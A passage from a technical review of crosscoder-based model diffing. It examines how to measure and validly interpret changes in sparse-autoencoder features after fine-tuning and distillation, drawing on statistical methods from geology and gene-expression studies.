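Minder and colleagues also tested whether the norms identify features that affect behaviour. They added selected chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, they split the 3,176 features that leaned most towards the chat model into two halves by norm. Adding the half with the most extreme norms closed 50% of the gap between the outputs over the first nine tokens measured, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the norm penalty,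 the half with the less extreme norms closed slightly more of the gap, but ranking those features by latent scaling did identify the more important ones.

All this weakens part of Shi and colleagues' conclusion. Shrinkage may have made some existing features look new after supervised fine-tuning. Decoupling would also add features specific to the base model, which Shi and colleagues interpret as features that supervised fine-tuning abandoned. However, they used the same penalty for reinforcement learning and found few features specific to either model, so the penalty alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two training methods. Their results are good evidence that supervised fine-tuning changed the activations more than reinforcement learning did, but weaker evidence that it created many new features. They could apply latent scaling to their existing crosscoders to check whether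 those features are new.

Yu and colleagues, using BatchTopK, found no model-specific features after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the difference from Shi and colleagues' result to the training data, because their student imitated the same teacher that later distilled it rather than a separate, stronger model. But their student saw only 704 examples and learned through a small set of added weights, whereas Shi and colleagues updated every weight on a far larger data set. Because the sparsity rule, the amount of training and the data all differ, comparing the two studies can't show which of these factors matters.

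### Newer crosscoder designs

BatchTopK helps because it doesn't penalise norms, so it doesn't push small ones to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because it limits how many features can be active at once, and a pair of base-only and chat-only features uses two of those places where a shared feature uses one.

BatchTopK's limit on active features also favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When they chose the active features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed the latent scaling test did not increase. A low count of chat-only features under BatchTopK may therefore miss small changes that training made.

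In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models given narrow extra training, such as on false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They looked for features that, when strengthened or weakened, changed the relevant behaviour. They found such a feature in all ten models with their own crosscoder design, but in only four or five with ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. Their design reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that are not shared, and trains those features to predict the difference between the two models' activations.

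A design meant to find differences between models might find some that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of a Llama model. The reserved features all had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506. This null test is useful but easy, since identical models have identical activations. A harder test would compare a model with a copy trained a little more on ordinary text.

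The dedicated feature crosscoder fixes in advance which features belong to which model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features, and sets the other model's norm to exactly zero for the first two groups. In an ordinary crosscoder comparing a Llama and a Qwen model, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so Qwen still used them a little. On artificial data with known concepts, the dedicated design found more of the concepts that only one model had, but it usually also produced more false positives.

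In this design, the researcher sets the number of exclusive features, just as they set $k$ in a TopK autoencoder. If they reserve 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features, finding that 5% of features are exclusive is not evidence about the models. The reserved features can also represent shared concepts, as *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) points out. That paper instead adds small networks to each layer of the base model to reproduce what fine-tuning changed, so every feature in those networks describes the change by construction.

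Another option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, so that no feature has to be divided between the models. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up by Minder's team, reports that this method closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models' outputs, compared with 60% for a crosscoder.

Relative norms also ignore where a feature's directions point. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one that uses only some of its parts on each token. Many features counted as shared because they had similar norms in both models, although their two directions were almost unrelated and in some cases opposite. This may only mean that models with different origins use different coordinates for the same concept, but it would be a warning sign in a comparison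 of a model with its fine-tuned version. In the Gemma crosscoders, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of shared features with the norm penalty and 61% with BatchTopK.

Researchers can also measure what a feature does in each model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows language models through their initial training, reports relative norms for each feature. It also estimates how much setting the feature to zero at each checkpoint would change the model's preference for the correct completion. A feature with equal norms at two checkpoints could still have a much larger effect at the later one.

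## What before-and-after comparisons can validly claim

Researchers who compare a model's features before and after training can make at least five kinds of claim. The table lists them in order of strength. The first three example sentences describe outcome A of the persona example, and the last two are invented.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A sentence it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A category's share rose | Shares for both models, with the same text, dictionary and labels | "Persona features rose from 20% to 50% of active features on this text." |
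| 2. One category grew relative to another | The ratio of the two categories in each model, with enough firings in both | "Persona features went from two for every three code features to five for every two." |
| 3. A category is active more or less often | Firings per token in each model, from a procedure that lets the total vary | "Active code features rose from 30 to 32 per token." |
| 4. Training caused the change | Both models reading the same text through the same dictionary, and a control run with different training | "Role-play training quadrupled persona activity, and equally long training on ordinary text didn't change it." |
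| 5. The change matters for behaviour | An experiment that alters the features and measures the output, with an equally large alteration of other features as a control | "Suppressing persona features made the model drop its character, and suppressing random features equally strongly did not." |

The first two sentences are also true of outcome B, but the third is false because active code features fell from 30 to 8. A stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones, since a researcher can show that some features control behaviour without knowing whether training changed them.

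Crosscoder norms can't establish claim 3, because a norm measures how much a feature contributes when it fires, not how often it fires. In their study of on-policy distillation, Yu and colleagues therefore developed a way to count firings separately for each model.

### Reading one model at a time

The study used three teachers, each to train a separate copy of the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on mathematics problems. For each teacher, Yu and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the student before distillation ($B$), the student after distillation ($O$) and the teacher ($T$). The encoder multiplies each model's activation vector by that model's weights ($W_B$, $W_O$ or $W_T$) and sums the results into a list $\mathbf{a}$ with one entry per feature. A feature fires when its entry is above a threshold, so it fires for the three models jointly rather than for any one of them.

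Entering one student's vector and leaving the other student's slot empty gives a largely arbitrary result. The two students' vectors differ by only 7% to 12% of their length. Training therefore determines the sum of $W_B$ and $W_O$ but has little effect on how that sum divides between them.

Suppose each vector is a single number, 1.0 before distillation and 1.1 after. The weights of two crosscoders could add up to 2 in different ways. The table leaves out the teacher's contribution.

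| Weights for the two students | Both students together | Trained student alone | Before, in both slots | After, in both slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | 1.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The two crosscoders give similar results for the students together but opposite results for the trained student alone. If the same student's vector goes into both slots, they agree. This is the *swap readout*:

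$$\mathbf{a}_s = (W_B + W_O)\,\mathbf{h}_s + W_T\mathbf{h}_T + \mathbf{b}$$

Yu and colleagues calculate it twice, with $s$ as the student before distillation and then after it. They keep the teacher's vector the same, so any difference between the two results comes from the student. In the real crosscoders, the arbitrary part of the one-slot reading was at least as large as the meaningful part, and only about a third of the active features matched those in the swap readout.

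The swap readout reconstructs the students' activations as well as the joint encoding does, and works about equally well for two checkpoints that were not used to train the crosscoder. However, the teacher's vector still influences which features fire. On a token where the teacher contributes strongly to a feature, the student could change considerably without switching that feature off, which would make the student look more stable than it is. A crosscoder trained on the two students alone would show how much this matters.

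### What distillation changed

Yu and colleagues counted feature firings on 3,019,499 tokens held out from the crosscoder's training. For each teacher, they considered the roughly 15,000 features that fired at least 100 times across the two checkpoints combined. The table gives the results, with accuracy averaged over three mathematics competitions. "Decision words" are words such as "Wait", "maybe" and "Therefore", where a chain of reasoning often changes direction or moves on.

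| Teacher | Student's accuracy | Features whose firing rate changed by less than 20% | Decision-word features among the 50 most changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL, the same student after reinforcement learning | 41.6% to 56.6% | 98.2% | 6 |
| Skywork, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning | 41.6% to 49.4% | 99.6% | 2 |
| R1-7B, a larger model from the student's own family | 41.6% to 43.5% | 99.4% | 0 |

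No feature that fired at least ten times in one checkpoint was silent in the other, so by this count training neither added nor removed a feature. This comparison uses how often features fire, without relying on category shares. It also shows that small changes in firing can accompany a large change in behaviour, since the first student gained 15 percentage points in accuracy while the firing of nearly all its features changed by less than 20%.

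Decision-word features are 0.4% of all features but 12% (six) of the 50 that changed most under JustRL. A random draw of 50 from all features would contain 0.2 of them on average. But only features with at least 1,000 firings could enter the top 50, and decision-word features may be more common in that group. If about 10,000 features qualified, including every decision-word feature in the dictionary, their share of that group would be 1.3%. Even then, a random draw of 50 would contain six or more less than once in 10,000 times, so the concentration under JustRL is convincing. It would contain two or more, as under Skywork, about 14% of the time, so the evidence for Skywork is weak.

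The individual counts for JustRL show why a concentration of changes isn't the same as growth or decline in a category:

| Words that activate the feature | Firings before | Firings after | Change | Teacher, compared with the student before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4,085 | 2,644 | −35% | −34% |
| Wait (another feature) | 15,947 | 11,914 | −25% | −22% |
| Hmm | 898 | 671 | −25% | −30% |
| So, Therefore | 26,007 | 17,033 | −35% | −36% |
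| So, Therefore (another feature) | 16,726 | 22,360 | +34% | +37% |
| maybe, perhaps | 16,556 | 23,576 | +42% | +52% |
| All six | 80,219 | 78,198 | −3% | 0% |

The sum of the six features hardly changed, because the rises and falls almost cancelled out. The two features for "So" and "Therefore" moved in opposite directions, and their sum fell by only 8%. A researcher could correctly report that distillation changed how the student uses decision-word features, but not that it made the category more or less active. These six are only the features that changed most, so the total for the whole category could have moved differently.

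A feature's label may also not describe most of its firings. Yu and colleagues call a feature a decision-word feature if at least 6 of its 12 strongest firings fall on a decision word. The label fits the first "Wait" feature well, since 86% of its firings in reasoning text fall on decision words. The figure is only 18% for the "maybe" feature and the first "So" feature. They fire mostly on nearby words, so a change in their firing rates mainly concerns the surrounding text.

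### Two kinds of log-ratio

Yu and colleagues measure the change in a feature with a log-ratio of its counts before and after training, $c$ and $c'$:

$$\log_2 \frac{c'+1}{c+1}$$

The 1 is a pseudocount that allows for zeros. Both models read the same tokens, so this is also the log-ratio of firing rates, and it supports claim 3. Aitchison's log-ratios compare two parts of one composition at the same time, and a change in such a log-ratio supports only claim 2.

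Subtracting one feature's log-ratio over time from another's gives the change in the log-ratio between them. The log-ratio over time is −0.63 for the first "Wait" feature and +0.51 for the "maybe" feature, so the log-ratio of "maybe" to "Wait" rose by 1.14. The "maybe" feature went from firing 4.1 times for each firing of the "Wait" feature to firing 8.9 times.

If the readout made every feature in the trained model fire 10% too often, the measured changes over time in "Wait" and "maybe" would both be wrong, but the change in the ratio between them would still be correct. However, the ratio can't show that "Wait" fell, because it would be the same if "Wait" had stayed level and "maybe" had risen by 120%.

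### A total that hardly moves

The study's BatchTopK crosscoders kept an average of 50 features active per token (the L0) during training, but the fixed threshold used afterwards lets L0 vary. Yu and colleagues report values between 48.7 and 50.5, but only for the joint encoding. A student with 55 active features before distillation and 45 after could produce a joint L0 close to 50, so L0 is still needed for each student separately.

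Before each reading, Yu and colleagues also rescale the student's activation vectors to the average length they had before training. This prevents features from crossing their thresholds only because every vector became longer, but it also means that the total number of active features excludes any effect of such lengthening.

Neither restriction could plausibly explain a 35% fall in one feature when almost all the others changed by less than 20%. The restrictions matter more for the claim that overall feature activity stayed the same, or for a change of 2% or 3% in a large category. Reporting L0 for each student with and without rescaling would make such small changes easier to interpret.

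### Attributing the change to training

If the original and trained models each write their own test text, a difference in their active features can come from the text. A chat model that has learned to write bullet points will have more formatting features active while it writes them, even if it represents bullet points exactly as before. Researchers can separate the two effects by having both models read both texts. Suppose the original model has 10 active formatting features per token on its own text and 18 on the trained model's text, while the trained model has 11 on the original model's text and 20 on its own. Most of the rise from 10 to 20 then comes from the text, since the original model also reaches 18 when it reads the trained model's text.

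The distillation study avoided this problem by using the same text throughout, so its firing rates describe how the students represent text they read, not what they write. Yu and colleagues examined writing separately, using the original student's answers to 200 problems. They looked at the 5% of steps where distillation had changed the student's predictions most. Under JustRL and Skywork, decision words were 4 to 7 times as common at those steps as at the average step.

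Using one dictionary for both models also means that a change of dictionary can't explain the differences found between them. A study that retrains its dictionary needs a null-step control to rule this out. However, Yu and colleagues trained only one crosscoder per setting, with one random seed, and report a single distillation run for each teacher. Repeated runs would show how much the list of most-changed features varies.

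The last column of the six-feature table is the best evidence that distillation caused those changes. The student moved in the teacher's direction on all six features, usually by almost the same percentage. Random disturbance would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Yu and colleagues ran further controls on another student, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before distillation, they briefly fine-tuned one version on the teacher's answers, a supervised step called a warm-up. The warm-up moved features about half as far as distillation did along the same pattern of change (a slope of 0.46). When they rotated the warm-up's effect on the activations to a random direction but kept its size, the slope was −0.03.

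The warm-up and distillation were both compared with the same original student. If an unusual sample of text made a feature's count too low for that student, both kinds of training would seem to raise it. A control for this error, which measured the two changes on separate sets of about a million tokens, still gave a slope of 0.39.

### From activity to behaviour

A feature can fire often and have little effect on what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features from two Gemma 2 models in two ways. The input score measures how well the words that activate a feature match the words associated with its direction. The output score measures how strongly amplifying the feature promotes the associated words. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last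 third.

Labels usually come from the texts on which a feature fires, so they describe its input better than its effect on output. For example, one feature fired strongly on the word "primary", but strengthening it only made the model repeat "school". Another had an input score of zero, but strengthening it produced fluent sentences about hair. A rise in features labelled "refusal" could therefore mean that the model recognises refusals more often, without refusing more often itself.

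Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the warm-up by changing the student's activations as it generated answers. At every token, they calculated how much the warm-up had changed each feature's strength and converted those changes into an activation vector. They added this vector to the activations of a student trained without the warm-up, or subtracted it from those of a student trained with it. As a control, they assigned the same changes in strength to the wrong features.

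| Student | Accuracy | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled without warm-up | 18.6% | |
| With the warm-up's feature changes added | 21.3% | +2.7 points (0.5 to 6.0) |
| With shuffled changes added | 15.9% | −2.7 points (−5.4 to 0.3) |
| Distilled after warm-up | 21.9% | |
| With the warm-up's feature changes removed | 19.2% | −2.7 points (−5.3 to −0.4) |
| With shuffled changes removed | 23.4% | +1.5 points (−0.8 to 4.1) |

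Adding the changes brought most of the warm-up's benefit, and removing them took most of it away. Shuffled changes did neither, so the benefit depends on which features change and not just on disturbing the model. The control was somewhat smaller than the main intervention, at 4.5% of the activation vector's length compared with 6.2%, and one of equal size would have been better. The intervals come from resampling the 100 test problems, so they don't cover variation between training runs or crosscoders.

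The experiment changed all the features at once. It supports the claim that the warm-up's feature changes account for most of its benefit, but it doesn't show that any one category, such as decision words, was responsible. Showing that would require intervening on one category at a time.

An effect from a single feature can also be hard to interpret. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) studied a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. The study used a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model it compares. Strengthening one feature reserved for the trained model raised the rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 test prompts (95% interval 48 to 82).

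Strengthening features reserved for the original model had no effect, but it couldn't have, because the design sets those features' directions in the trained model to zero. Shportko and colleagues treat this result only as a check of their code. Replacing the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, without strengthening any features, had already raised correct tool choices from 19% to about 50% on average across 48 crosscoders. Strengthening random features by the same amount would therefore be a more informative control. The 65 points are also the best result from a search over several strengths and numbers of features, which tends to overstate the effect. The experiment is good evidence that the feature can control tool use, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning taught tool use mainly through that feature.

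### Can some features serve as a reference?

Geologists work out how much of each element a rock gained or lost by comparing that element with one whose amount did not change. The equivalent for a language model would be a set of features that training should not affect, such as features for place names or dates when the training is about algebra.

With a threshold dictionary, researchers can count firings directly, so they don't need a reference to recover the total, but a reference still helps them check the measurement. If features for place names, dates and bird species all fire 10% less often after algebra training, the likely cause is a general change, such as shorter activation vectors or a dictionary that fits the trained model less well.

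Many features seem stable enough to serve as a reference. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), typically only about 5% of features adapted when a language model learned to process images. But a feature can change even when its topic looks unrelated to the training. In the warm-up experiment of Yu and colleagues, which involved mathematics training, the count for a feature that fired almost entirely on a garbled character from web pages fell from 16,493 to 1,092. A reference should therefore contain many features, and their median change is safer to use than the mean.

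Researchers also need to choose the reference without looking for features that give the result they want. *Testing for differential abundance in compositional counts data* (2019) recommends choosing microbes whose ratios to one another are stable, without using information about which samples come from patients. With enough samples, researchers can choose the reference on one part of the data and test for changes on the other. For a language model, they could use half the prompts for each step and check the reference on models that received unrelated training.

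Biologists who measure gene activity have a standard test of stability, called geNorm. It rests on the idea that two ideal reference genes keep the same ratio in every sample, as *Validation of reference gene stability for normalization of RT-qPCR in Phytophthora capsici* explains. For each of $n$ candidates, the score is the average variability of its log-ratios with the others:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \mathrm{SD}\left(\log_2 \frac{x_i}{x_k}\right)$$

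where SD is the standard deviation across samples. A low score means a stable set of ratios, but not necessarily stable amounts. *Reference Genes Selection and Normalization of Oxidative Stress Responsive Genes* gives this as the method's main limitation, because genes under common control can rise and fall together. If training made every reference feature fire 20% less often, all their ratios would stay the same and each would get a perfect score of zero.

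We can't detect such a common shift from shares, as *Robust Differential Abundance Test in Compositional Data* (2021) notes about its own reference set, but we can detect it from firing counts in a threshold dictionary. If the reference moved, the geologists' correction for lost titanium applies. A category that seems to have grown by 20% relative to the reference actually grew by 8% if the reference fell by 10%, and didn't grow if the reference fell by 17%.

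The correction is less reliable with a TopK dictionary, where a reference would be most useful. When a rock loses mass, the concentration of every immobile element rises by the same factor, but new features in a TopK list push out only the weakest ones. Strong reference features may keep firing while weak code features disappear, so no single factor corrects both. Choosing reference features about as strong as those in the category would reduce this problem, but replacing TopK with a threshold is simpler.

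Reference features must also keep their meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, warns that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning. Current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. With a frozen dictionary, a place-name feature might fire less often because the model now represents places in a slightly different direction.

If researchers retrain the dictionary, the reference features must reappear in the new one. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six statistics from a single training run to predict which features are stable, meaning they reappear after retraining. With 64 active features per token, the prediction ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing rate alone. With 256 active features per token, almost no features were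 stable, so a reference made of individual features would be unlikely to reappear after retraining.

### How to report a comparison

Most of the information needed to judge these claims takes little extra space:

1. For each model, report L0, the number of tokens and the firings per category beside the shares, and explain whether the procedure fixes the total.
2. Give each category's share of the dictionary. For a list of the most-changed features, calculate this baseline over the features that could have entered the list.
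3. Have both models read identical text. If the question is about what the models write, also have each model read the other's output.
4. Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, and keep the before and after measurements of each prompt together.
5. Repeat the analysis with several dictionaries trained from different random seeds.
6. Try other reasonable groupings and labels, and report the changes in the largest features within each category.
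7. State the range of totals for which each conclusion holds.

Researchers should resample whole prompts rather than individual tokens because tokens from one passage resemble one another. Yu and colleagues' three million tokens come from 5,909 sequences of 511 counted tokens each. If a feature's firings within a sequence have an average correlation of only 0.01, the variance of its estimated firing rate is $1 + 510 \times 0.01 = 6.1$ times what it would be for independent tokens, and the standard error is about 2.5 times as large. If several sequences come from one document, researchers should resample whole documents.

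An interval measures only the variation in what the researchers resample. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of vision models, resamples features while keeping the trained autoencoders fixed, so its intervals measure only variation between features, as the paper states. Likewise, an interval from resampled prompts doesn't show what a second dictionary would have given, so researchers should report the results from each dictionary separately. Gerasimov and colleagues also combine dictionaries by pooling the features that reappear most reliably across runs and briefly training the result. The combined dictionary depends less on the random seed and reconstructs activations just as well.

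Other groupings are worth trying because a category can hide opposite changes, like those of the two "So" features.

McGovern and colleagues provide a model for testing a range of totals in their reanalysis of a comparison between healthy thyroid tissue and normal-looking tissue beside a tumour. The original kind of analysis implied that total gene activity was 26% lower beside the tumour. They repeated the analysis assuming totals from about 2.5 times lower to 2.5 times higher. One of the 50 gene sets they tested stayed significant throughout. Several others lost significance if the total was 30% lower instead of 26%.

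The ALDEx2 program automates a similar check by repeating an analysis while assuming more uncertainty about the total each time. In a yeast data set described by Dos Santos and Gloor, adding even a small amount of uncertainty halved the number of significant genes.

For a single category share, the check takes one division. If the share goes from $p$ to $p'$, the category's amount stays the same when

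$$\frac{T_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}}} = \frac{p}{p'}$$

A category's activity is unchanged if total activity after training equals the old total times the category's old share divided by its new share. The category's activity rises if the total is above that point and falls if it is below. Readers can apply this to published studies that give only shares. For the smaller Gemma model that Ferrao and colleagues studied, if we accept the labels, style activity rose unless total activity fell by more than 61%, and alignment activity fell unless total activity rose by more than 77%.
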